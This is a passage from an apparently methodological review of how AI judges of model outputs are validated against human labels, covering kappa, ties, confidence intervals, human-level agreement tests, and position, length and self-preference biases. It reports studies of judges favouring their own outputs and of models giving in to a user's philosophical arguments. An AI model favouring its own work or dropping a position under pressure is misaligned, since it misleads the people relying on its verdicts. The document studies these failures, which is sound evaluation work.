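| Percent agreement | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Percent agreement, F1 and kappa all favour judge B. Collot and colleagues conclude that B is the wrong choice, but kappa computed from their counts is 0.42 for B and 0.38 for A, and the case is closer than they suggest. Judge A makes a difference between two models look about 25% larger, but the random scatter in its estimates is also about 24% larger because it flags more responses. At this violation rate, the two judges would detect a difference between models about equally well. B is slightly better at lower rates, and A is clearly better only when violations are fairly common.

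Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75.2% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked models best, compared with 67.5% for percent agreement and 61.7% for F1. But they drew the judges' sensitivities and false-alarm rates uniformly from 0 to 1, which made half of the judges worse than guessing, so the margin may differ for judges anyone would seriously consider. Balanced accuracy is still the best single figure for a rare label, mainly because it means the same thing on every dataset. Collot and colleagues don't recommend it for pairwise choices, where the labels are already balanced and percent agreement works well.

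They also object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, while the judge is meant to match the truth. That objection holds only if the reference labels are correct, and the crowd workers' labels for factual errors were often wrong.

### Agreement and kappa for 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) computed both kinds of figure in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers, ranging from small open models to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used three benchmarks. MT-Bench, the source of the best-known claim of human-level agreement, supplied 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. They call percent agreement "exact match".

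| | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, lowest to highest | 78.8–85.1% | 64.5–96.4% | 82.9–95.6% |
| Kappa, lowest to highest | 0.38–0.51 | 0.27–0.88 | 0.62–0.90 |
| Average gap | 39 points | 24 points | 10 points |

On MT-Bench, exact match exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. By their account, a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

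Correcting for chance can't reduce 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.48 when the labels are balanced. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. With three, it gives 0.78, because chance agreement falls to a third. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%, which with two labels means that one of them covers more than four fifths of the items. Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced.

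A more likely cause is that the two figures cover different items. Their exact match leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes ties, although they never say so outright. The appendix lists all 2,391 MT-Bench items with the labels A, B and tie, and the discussion puts chance agreement at about one third, which makes sense only with three labels. If the kappa does include ties, a value of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement over all items.

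Roughly 20 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48 come from dropping ties from the 85% figure, and roughly 17 come from the correction for chance. The judge matches people on 85% of the clear pairs but, if a third of the human labels are ties, on only about a quarter of the tied ones. The 20 and 17 points are estimates that depend on the labels being evenly balanced. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, which would give the exact split.

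The paper also states in one sentence that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it. Chance agreement is 50% when two labels are split 50–50 and 82% when they are split 90–10.

Results from RewardBench, which has no ties, support the explanation based on ties. With two balanced labels, the gap between agreement and kappa equals the share of pairs the judge gets wrong. The judges averaged 91% exact match on RewardBench, so the expected gap is nine points, and the observed average was ten. The labels are balanced only because Norman and colleagues shuffled the responses. The standard loader puts every chosen response in position A, so the human label never varies and kappa is zero however accurate the judge is.

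The kappa values are still valid, and so is the advice to report them. But a reader can't correct another study's 85% agreement rate by subtracting the 34-to-41-point gap from it.

Judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. Part of this is noise, since the kappas of the judges ranked fifth to seventeenth on MT-Bench are within 0.035 of one another, and each has a sampling error of around 0.03 even if all 2,391 items are independent. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals because they scored each whole benchmark, not a sample from it. That is reasonable for describing the benchmark, but a developer who picks a judge from the ranking will use that judge on other data.

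Llama's fall is too large to be noise, since it agreed with only 66% of JudgeBench's labels while the leaders agreed with over 95%. The likely reason is that MT-Bench records which answer people prefer and JudgeBench records which is correct, and a judge can be decent at one and bad at the other. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in several models, which probably hurt those models' results most on JudgeBench's mathematics and coding problems. Either way, their recommendation to validate a judge on at least one benchmark of each type is sensible.

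The paper also reports position bias and length bias, which an agreement coefficient doesn't measure. A judge can be consistent and still biased, since one that always chose the response in position A would repeat its verdicts perfectly. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest alpha of 0.992, but the share of wins it gave to position A was 19 points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points. The correlation between a response's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, although the paper tested only one set of instructions.

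### Ties and abstentions

The MT-Bench gap shows how much measured agreement can depend on a rule for ties that most readers will never notice. The same problem arises when a judge can answer "cannot assess" or gives an unusable answer. Rao and Callison-Burch take 100 items on which both people and the judge could answer "met", "not met" or "cannot assess", and score the same labels under three rules.

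| Rule for "cannot assess" | Items used | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item if either side abstained | 70 | 71.4% | 0.416 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.394 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 60.0% | 0.370 |

Dropping items on which either the judge or the human abstains measures how well the judge does when both give a verdict. Counting abstentions as "not met" suits a system in which an unverified criterion earns no reward, but it hides the difference between a judge that abstains and one that confidently answers "not met". Treating abstention as a third label also tests whether the judge abstains on the same items as people. This requires deciding whether a disagreement between "cannot assess" and "met" should be penalised less than one between "not met" and "met".

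Dropping the items a judge abstains on is the most common cause of inflated agreement figures. Judges tend to abstain on hard items, so the remaining items are easier than the full set, and a judge can raise its score by abstaining more. The remedy is to report coverage, the share of items the judge gave a verdict on, next to the agreement rate. A kappa of 0.7 with 5% abstentions is a much better result than the same kappa with 40%.

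Zhao and colleagues found a case in which ties hid a real loss. They built 100 pairs in which both responses gave the correct answer, but one explained it fully and the other skipped a step but included citations. Their two annotators agreed on every pair and preferred the full explanation in 91. The researchers then told three commercial judges, with increasing firmness, to ignore citations. The firmer instructions stopped the judges from rewarding citations but also turned verdicts for the better response into ties. Accuracy on other pairs, where one answer was plainly wrong, stayed at 93% or above.

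At the strictest setting, the judge never picked the worse response, so an agreement rate that leaves out its ties would have been 100% on those 91 pairs, even though the judge was becoming less able to tell the responses apart. Zhao and colleagues call the strictest instructions a stress test, but some milder ones, closer to what developers use, had a similar effect.

A high tie rate isn't necessarily a fault, because a tie is the right answer on pairs with identical content and a reasonable one on borderline pairs. A developer can tell these ties from those where the judge should have picked a winner only by checking them against human labels that also allow ties.

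### Rubrics with many criteria

A rubric produces several verdicts per response, and there are at least three ways to combine them. Micro-averaging pools every decision into one table and computes kappa once. Macro-averaging computes kappa for each criterion and averages the results. Item-level agreement first turns each response's verdicts into one result, such as pass or fail, and then compares those results.

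Rao and Callison-Burch imagine an easy criterion that 80% of responses meet, with a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that 5% meet, with a kappa of 0.2. The macro-average of the two kappas is 0.55, and they put the pooled figure at about 0.85.

Pooling can mislead even more. Suppose a judge never reads the responses and always answers "met" for the easy criterion and "not met" for the hard one. Kappa computed separately for each criterion is 0, but in the pooled table the judge agrees with people on 87.5% of decisions, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.75. The pooled kappa is high because the judge's fixed answers match the usual result for each criterion, which doesn't help in choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

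A smaller problem with macro-averaging arises when people and the judge all give every response the same label on some criterion. Agreement is then perfect, but kappa is undefined because it is 0 divided by 0. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* records such cases as 0, which would lower an average as if the judge had failed. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend marking them as not applicable and giving the counts.

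When rubric scores are used as the reward, the item-level figure is the closest to what training uses, and it can be much lower than the others. If a judge is right on 95% of its decisions on single criteria and its errors are independent, it gets all ten criteria in a rubric right on only about 60% of responses.

### How precise the figure is

An agreement rate from a sample has a margin of error. For 85% agreement on 300 independent items, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 300), or about 2.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±4 points, from 81% to 89%. With 100 items it would be ±7 points, and with 1,000 about ±2. If there are two balanced labels, the interval for kappa is twice as wide, so a kappa of 0.70 on 300 items has an interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.78.

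This formula is unreliable when agreement is near 0% or 100%. If a judge agrees with people on 50 items out of 50, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which Zhao and colleagues use for such cases, runs from 93% to 100%.

The bootstrap is the easiest way to get a 95% confidence interval for kappa and the other coefficients. A program randomly draws items from the original set, with repeats allowed, to make a new set of the same size, then recomputes the coefficient. It repeats this a couple of thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

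Both methods assume that the items are independent, but rubric decisions rarely are. If a judge misreads a response, it may get several criteria wrong at once. Suppose the 300 decisions come from 60 responses scored on five criteria each. If the errors within a response have a correlation of 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 300 decisions then contain as much information as 100 independent ones, and the true margin is ±7 points instead of ±4.

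The solution is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole responses, keeping each response's decisions together. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* does this with its base items, and Rao and Callison-Burch recommend it for rubrics in general. If several responses share a prompt, the bootstrap should resample whole prompts. Running the judge five times on 60 responses only shows how stable its verdicts are, and the sample still has 60 items rather than 300.

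A comparison between two judges needs a confidence interval for the difference in their agreement rates, computed on the same items. Suppose one judge agrees with people on 85% of 300 items and another on 82%. They will give the same verdict on most items, and only the items where they differ affect the comparison. If the first judge alone agrees with people on 21 items and the second alone on 12, the first leads by three percentage points with a margin of error of almost four, so we can't tell from this sample which judge is better.

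## Testing a claim of human-level agreement

Developers often compare how often an AI judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. If the judge agrees with people 78% of the time and two people agree 75% of the time, the judge seems to have reached human level. This comparison is more useful than the 78% alone because it accounts for how hard the pairs are to judge. But it is easy to get wrong, and even a proper comparison proves less than "human-level" suggests.

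### The original figures from MT-Bench

The best-known version of the claim comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Six chatbots, from GPT-4 down to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, answered the 80 MT-Bench questions and a follow-up to each. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie whenever its verdict changed with the order. They concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, and that people agreed with each other at the same rate.

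| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, ties excluded | 85% | 81% |
| First answer, ties included | 66% | 63% |
| Follow-up, ties excluded | 85% | 82% |
| Follow-up, ties included | 66% | 67% |

The claim's 80% figure depends on leaving out ties, which removes about a third of the comparisons. GPT-4 is within four points of the human figure in every row, so the "same as people" part of the claim doesn't depend on that choice. Its four-point lead in the top row is about as large as the margin of error, so the data support "about equal" but not "better".

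The mix of chatbots helped bring GPT-4's rate of agreement with people close to the rate at which people agreed with each other. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Almost everyone agrees on the easiest pairs, so even a mediocre judge can match human agreement on them.

When an annotator's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment, including its reasoning, and asked whether it was reasonable. Annotators said yes in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Even if the researchers counted only the original votes, reading GPT-4's reasoning may have raised agreement by leading annotators to judge later pairs more as GPT-4 does.

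### Why human–human agreement is not a ceiling

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues give an example in an appendix. Three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human–human agreement is 33%. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%.

The same effect can appear across a whole dataset. Assume that each pair of responses has a preference that most people share, and that every annotator picks it with probability h, independently of the others. Two people agree if both pick the majority preference or if neither does, so their agreement rate is

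h² + (1 − h)²

If two people agree 75% of the time, h is about 0.85. A judge that always picks the majority preference will therefore agree with a single person about 85% of the time, ten points higher than the rate at which people agree with each other.

A judge that picks the majority preference with probability q agrees with one person at a rate of

qh + (1 − q)(1 − h)

This equals the human–human rate when q = h. Under these assumptions, a judge that matches the human–human rate finds the majority preference as often as one typical annotator. That may be enough for a developer who would otherwise collect one human label per pair. A panel is more accurate. With h at 0.85, the majority vote of three people finds the majority preference 94% of the time. Running the judge three times does not improve accuracy in this way if it repeats its mistakes.

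The formula assumes that h is the same for every pair, and the ceiling can be much lower if it isn't. If people are unanimous on half the pairs in a dataset and evenly split on the other half, they again agree with each other 75% of the time, but no judge can agree with them more often than that, because nothing predicts how a person will vote on the split pairs. In general, if h varies from pair to pair, the ceiling is between the human–human rate and the value of h from the formula. For the first answers in MT-Bench without ties, that is between 81% and 89%. Zheng and colleagues put the upper bound at 90%, the rate at which individuals agreed with the human majority, but that majority apparently includes each individual's own vote, which inflates the figure. The best of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026 reached 85.1% on MT-Bench, no better than GPT-4 in 2023, and both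 may already be close to the ceiling.

The other weak assumption is that people's errors are independent. People often make the same mistake, and human–human agreement then measures how similar their choices are rather than how often they are right. In a hypothetical set of comparisons, a fifth of the pairs contain a confident false answer that fools 85% of people, and on the remaining pairs 85% of people choose the better response. People still agree with each other 75% of the time and the formula still gives an h of 0.85, but a typical annotator picks the better response only 71% of the time. A judge that always picks the better response also agrees with people 71% of the time, so it seems to fall short of human level. A judge that always follows the majority, including when the majority is fooled, agrees with people 85% of the time and so appears superhuman.

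### A comparison across different pairs

The example at the start of this section resembles a real one. The best version of Lee and colleagues' summarization judge agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs. They compared this with a human–human rate of 73–77% from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work, which produced the dataset, and concluded that the judge performed well in absolute terms.

The 78.0% covers only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. Annotators had scored their confidence, and Lee and colleagues kept the pairs with scores of 1, 2, 8 or 9, at the two ends of the scale. They describe the 73–77% simply as the agreement rate for the dataset. The filter follows Stiennon and colleagues' own evaluation procedure, so the human range might cover similar pairs, but Lee and colleagues don't establish that it does. It is also unclear from the comparison whether the people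 were trained labellers or crowd workers.

The filter could reverse the conclusion if the human range covers all pairs. If people pick the majority preference 95% of the time on the confident pairs, two people would agree on 90.5% of them. A judge with 78% agreement would then pick the majority preference only 81% of the time, far less often than a typical person.

The 95% is an assumption, and it may be too high, since one annotator's confidence doesn't guarantee that others would agree. But even if the filter raises h by only slightly more than about two percentage points, the judge is worse than a typical person. A human–human rate of 75% implies an h of 0.85, and two people agree 78% of the time when h is about 0.87. If the human range does come from the same kind of confident pairs, the judge is level with a typical person or slightly ahead.

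With the best instructions, the judge's agreement rates in dialogue were lower, at 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. These results don't settle the matter, because the researchers applied no confidence filter to them, and the lower figures could reflect either the missing filter or harder tasks.

### Using the same pairs and the same reference labels

To avoid this problem, a developer can have at least three people label every pair in the test and compare the judge with them on the same pairs. The judge and the people must also be scored against the same reference labels, and a mismatch there is harder to spot.

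A judge that is exactly as good as a typical annotator can look better or worse than people, depending on how the developer scores the annotators. If the judge and each annotator pick the response most people prefer 85% of the time, two annotators agree with each other on about 75% of pairs. The judge agrees with the majority vote of three annotators on about 81%, because the vote cancels some individual errors, so it looks six points better than people. But if the developer scores each annotator against that same vote, the annotators get about 87%, because each of them helped to decide it, and the judge looks six points worse.

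This mismatch still occurs in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, a 2026 benchmark paper. The paper scores its AI judges against the majority label of five experts on 135 items per judge, and reports kappas of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77. It notes that each figure falls within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. But if two experts had a kappa of 0.80 on balanced yes-or-no labels, a judge as good as a typical expert should reach about 0.89 against a majority of five. A judge within the experts' pairwise range could therefore be noticeably worse than a typical expert. The judges may still be good enough for their purpose, since 0.82 is a high kappa, but the comparison with the experts adds little support.

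The developer can solve this problem by setting aside one annotator, comparing that annotator and the judge with the remaining annotators, and repeating this for every annotator. Both are then scored against the same reference labels, which neither helped produce.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

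For each item, the test removes one annotator and measures how many of the others agree with the judge and how many agree with the removed person. If the judge does at least as well, it gets a point, and if the person does at least as well, they get a point. Both get one when they do equally well. Averaging the points over all items gives an advantage probability for the judge, ρ_f, and one for the person, ρ_h. The judge beats that person if a paired t-test shows that

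ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The test repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests at once, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks where annotators choose between categories, the best possible judge under this scoring always predicts the majority vote. Such a judge has an advantage probability of 1 whatever the human–human rate is, so the test can identify a judge that represents the group better than any individual does. However, the majority can be wrong, and a judge that shares the annotators' mistakes will pass more easily than one that avoids them.

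The allowance, ε, has a large effect on the result. In a hypothetical set of 100 items, the judge is closer to the other annotators on 10, the removed expert is closer on 15, and they do equally well on 75. The judge's advantage probability is 0.85 and the expert's is 0.90. With ε at 0.2, the judge beats the expert under the test (p ≈ 0.002), although it did slightly worse. With ε at 0.1, the judge doesn't beat the expert (p ≈ 0.16).

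Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 when the judge is compared with experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more and are harder to match. When they varied the allowance for four models on their ten datasets, nearly all the models failed below 0.05 and nearly all passed above 0.3. A pass at 0.2 therefore means that the judge is not much worse than an expert and far cheaper. Developers sometimes want that, but the recommended value is hard to defend where experts are needed because mistakes are dangerous. Calderon and colleagues do list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons to choose a different value.

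The results were mixed for the six models tested, all from 2024 or earlier. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting, but none passed on MT-Bench. With basic instructions, GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of the MT-Bench comparisons, while two people agreed on 66%, so it would have counted as human-level by the usual comparison. Yet it beat none of the annotators, even with the allowance for experts.

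That failure doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than the annotators, because passing requires positive evidence in the judge's favour. The MT-Bench sample had 120 comparisons with about two annotators each, so removing one annotator usually left only one other for comparison. A small or noisy sample makes a pass unlikely, however good the judge is.

A pass also applies only to the task and instructions tested. On skin-lesion images, the models passed for color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On SummEval, a set of summaries with expert ratings, no model passed with instructions alone, but two passed once the prompt included four examples with human scores. A developer who needs verdicts on several criteria should run the test for each one.

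The original test works best when the same few people label every item, which is rarely true of crowd-sourced data. *AltRA-Test* (2026) introduces a version for datasets without shared annotators. This version draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement within the mixed panel is about as high as within the all-human panel. It repeats this on many resampled sets of items. About 100 items are often enough for this version too. On real datasets, language models passed in about half of the setups, and the task affected the result more than any other factor. A claim of human-level agreement on one task is therefore weak evidence about another task.

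### The z-score test in Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* uses a different standard, under which a judge passes if its agreement with people falls within the normal variation among people. Three trained annotators scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a correct reference answer, and 54 judges did the same. The average kappa between two people was 0.801. The test calculates

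z = (judge's average kappa with people − average human–human kappa) / standard deviation of the human–human kappas

The paper calls a judge "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if its z is above 1. The 27 judges in the paper's top tier include 23 that are human-like and four that are super-consistent.

Testing the judge and the people on identical items is a strength, but the standard deviation is unreliable. With three annotators, there are only three human–human kappas to calculate it from, so the width of the human range depends largely on chance. If the three pairs happen to agree equally well, the range is tiny and almost every judge falls outside it. If one annotator is careless, the range widens and worse judges pass.

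The published z-scores also don't match the baseline of 0.801. One judge has a kappa of 0.798, slightly below the human average, so its z-score should be negative, but it is listed as +0.61. The text gives the kappas of human-like judges as 0.781 to 0.816, but 16 of the 27 judges in the top tier are below 0.781. The paper mentions that the human average depends on which judge is in the group, which might explain the mismatch, although its formula uses only agreement between people.

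A reader can ignore the z-scores and compare the kappas directly. Only five of the 54 judges reached the human kappa of 0.801, but the weakest judge in the top tier had a kappa of 0.753, about 0.05 lower, so the whole tier is fairly close to human agreement. However, the judges were checking answers against a reference, which is much easier than choosing the better of two open-ended responses. The human baseline is also unusually demanding, because the annotators had completed a 350-task pilot that required 80% accuracy.

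### When people themselves rarely agree

A low human baseline makes human-level agreement easy to reach. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether language models abandon a position when a user challenges it with a philosophical argument. In one item, the model first affirms a stable commitment to avoiding harm, then faces an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work that such commitments are stories made up after the fact. GPT-4o compared the responses before and after the argument and classified the model as having held its position, partly given in or fully given in.

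| Held or gave in | Items | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 30 | 0.395 |
| Judge and a person, same items | 30 | 0.405–0.469 |
| Judge and a person, full sample | 152 | 0.514 |

The middle row is the fair comparison with the human figure because it covers the same items. Comparing 0.514 with 0.395 would make the judge look much better than people, but part of that gap comes from the different items. Even on the same items, a sample of 30 is too small to rank the judge and the annotators. Two people agreed on 70% of these items, with a margin of error of about 16 points, so their kappa could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.7.

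Au and Noronha conclude that the main source of error is ambiguity in the labels rather than a systematic failure of the judge. This is plausible because most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, such as "held" and "partly gave in". But the same figures could come from unclear instructions or hurried annotators, and a judge with a consistent bias could also score around 0.4 against labels this noisy. Low agreement between people makes a bad judge harder to detect, so it isn't evidence that the judge is good.

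The ambiguity also affects the benchmark's main result, the share of responses in which a model gave in at least partly. Ministral 8B, the most easily swayed model, gave in at least partly in 86.7% of its responses, but fully in only 12.2%. Most of the 86.7% therefore depends on the distinction between holding a position and partly giving in, where people and the judge disagreed most.

Clearer definitions and a second round of labelling would help distinguish between the explanations. If people then agree with each other much more often but the judge's agreement with them stays near 0.4, the judge was part of the problem. If people still disagree after careful work, the item probably has more than one defensible label, and the developer should record all of them or stop using that distinction as a score.

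## Finding errors that an agreement rate hides

An agreement rate shows how often a judge disagrees with people, but not on which pairs or in favour of which response. Suppose a test set has 800 easy pairs, on which a judge agrees with people 95% of the time, and 200 close pairs, on which it agrees 45% of the time. The judge matches people on 760 + 90 = 850 pairs, so its agreement rate is 85%. But two strong models may differ mainly on the close pairs, where the judge does no better than chance.

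How much a judge's errors distort a comparison depends on whether they are random or systematic. Say that, out of 200 close pairs, people prefer model A on 120 and model B on 80. A judge that makes random errors on 55% of each group picks A on 98 pairs and reports a near tie. Another judge prefers longer responses, which B tends to write. It is wrong on 110 of the pairs where people prefer A and right on all 80 where they prefer B, so it reports 190 wins for B. Both judges agree with people on 90 of the close pairs, and both can have an overall agreement rate of 85%. Random errors pull a result towards a tie, but a larger sample can still reveal the difference if the judge is right more than half the time. A larger sample doesn't correct the second judge's bias, and it makes the wrong result look more certain.

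*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a real case of systematic error. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, checked short science answers against lists of ten points that each answer should make. Only 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong, but it credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and rejected 0.1% of the points they made. Five of the 130 points on the lists accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

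### Splitting the rate by topic, difficulty and consensus

The easiest check is to compute agreement separately for groups of items. The developer should choose the groups in advance, because anyone who searches through twenty of them will probably find one that looks unusual by chance.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) shows that a single agreement figure can hide large differences between criteria. The paper compares three open models' ratings of summaries in SummEval with human ratings. The best agreement between a judge and the experts was a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.726, for factual consistency. Agreement on fluency was much lower and sometimes negative. The experts' agreement with each other also varied by criterion, with an alpha of 0.798 for consistency and 0.398 for relevance.

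The developer can use the gap in strength between the models that wrote the two responses to measure difficulty independently of the judge's mistakes, but human consensus is often more informative. With five labels per pair, the developer can report agreement separately for pairs that split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. Even a judge that always sides with the majority matches only 60% of the labels on the 3–2 pairs, so a low rate there may be unavoidable, while errors on the unanimous pairs are more likely to reflect a flaw in the judge.

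These figures are imprecise because the groups are small. The 45% on 200 close pairs has a margin of error of seven points, so the judge could well be right on half of such pairs or slightly more.

### Position bias

To test for position bias, the developer shows the judge every pair twice, swapping the order the second time. A judge that picks the same response both times wasn't relying on position. If it picks the response shown first both times, or the one shown second both times, it has chosen a different response each time because of position.

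Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, ran this test on pairs of news summaries. Swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. A judge choosing at random would reverse half the time, so Llama 2 must have been choosing mostly by position. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, but Norman and colleagues' 2026 figures show that position bias persists.

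A reversal rate alone doesn't show which position the judge favours. Suppose a judge reverses on 60 of 300 pairs when the order is swapped, choosing whichever response comes first on 45 of them and whichever comes second on 15. Without a preference for either position, the split would be close to 30–30, so this judge clearly favours the first. The reversal rate also rises when the responses in each pair are close in quality, because a slight bias is then enough to change the verdict. Two judges' reversal rates are therefore comparable only if both judged the same pairs.

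The developer must then combine the two verdicts. Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities, while Zheng and colleagues counted any change of verdict as a tie. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, kept the winner if the judge picked one in one order and called a tie in the other. They recorded a tie only when the two winners conflicted or both verdicts were ties. All three methods stop position from favouring one model, but none supplies the consistent judgement that is missing when the judge's choice changes with the order. Llama 2 would have given a consistent choice on only about one pair in nine.

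A point's position in a rubric may also affect how often the judge gets it wrong. In Zhu's data, the judge was wrong on 14.4% of verdicts about the first point in the rubric, three times its overall rate. But each question's rubric had a fixed order, so the first points may have been harder to check. Shuffling the points would separate the effect of position from that of difficulty.

### Length bias

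*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known correction for length bias. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. To test how easily length could change the result, the researchers told several models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary responses.

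| Instruction | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

One sentence in the prompt could shift the same model's win rate by as much as 41 points. The correction reduced this to about ten points.

It works by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

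The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The model term represents the general difference in quality between the two models, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is φ · tanh(d / s), where d is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect, estimated separately for each model. Because tanh levels off, doubling an already very long response adds little. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how the model would have done with responses as long as the baseline's.

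The correction only partly removes the effect of length. Telling Claude 2.1 to give more detail still raised its corrected win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%, enough to match a version of GPT-4 that had been five points ahead. The correction also makes a new kind of cheating possible. If a developer cuts a model's bad responses down to a few characters, the regression can attribute the losses to shortness. This trick raised GPT-4's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%.

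Matching by length is simpler. The developer computes the win rate separately for pairs where the model's response is longer and pairs where it is shorter, then averages the two rates. Dubois and colleagues found this method less reliable because one group can contain very few pairs and because the truncation trick gained 40.8 points.

Both methods treat every effect of length as an error, but a longer response may win because it contains more useful information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates win rates into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness, and information mass, which grows with length. The 41.9% in the table could therefore reflect leftover bias or a real loss of content. Dubois and colleagues support the correction mainly by showing that it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models.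 The improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Arena voters may also like long answers.

A developer can use human labels to test directly whether an AI judge favours longer responses more than people do. The developer compares the judge's error rate on pairs where people preferred the shorter response with its error rate on pairs where they preferred the longer one. If the judge is wrong on 25% of the first group and 8% of the second, it favours length more than the annotators do. The comparison does not detect any length bias that the annotators share.

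### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it favours its own model's output over responses that people consider equally good. Panickssery and colleagues studied this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which summarized 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets and then compared the summaries. If two judges agreed about a pair of summaries, one written by each judge, their probabilities of choosing their own summary would add up to 1. The sums were higher than 1, which shows that the judges disagreed in their own favour, but not which of them was wrong.

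Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models favoured their own summaries because they recognized them. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so over 90% of the time. Models that recognized their own summaries better also favoured them more, including models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks such as counting vowels. In another test, the researchers swapped the labels that told the judge who wrote each summary. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary falsely labelled as their own. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation between recognition and preference doesn't prove recognition is the cause.

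Later studies tested whether judges' preference for their own responses is justified by quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference score for quality from the score a judge gives its own response, so a judge that rates its good work highly isn't counted as biased. Chen and colleagues used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check which answer was right. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, the strongest judges were right about 95% of the time when they chose their own answer. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

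That 86% may overstate self-preference, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may also struggle to judge anyone else's solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They replaced the judge's own wrong or inferior response with one from another model that had also failed, and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. Across 37,448 comparisons, only about 10% of the apparent self-preference remained.

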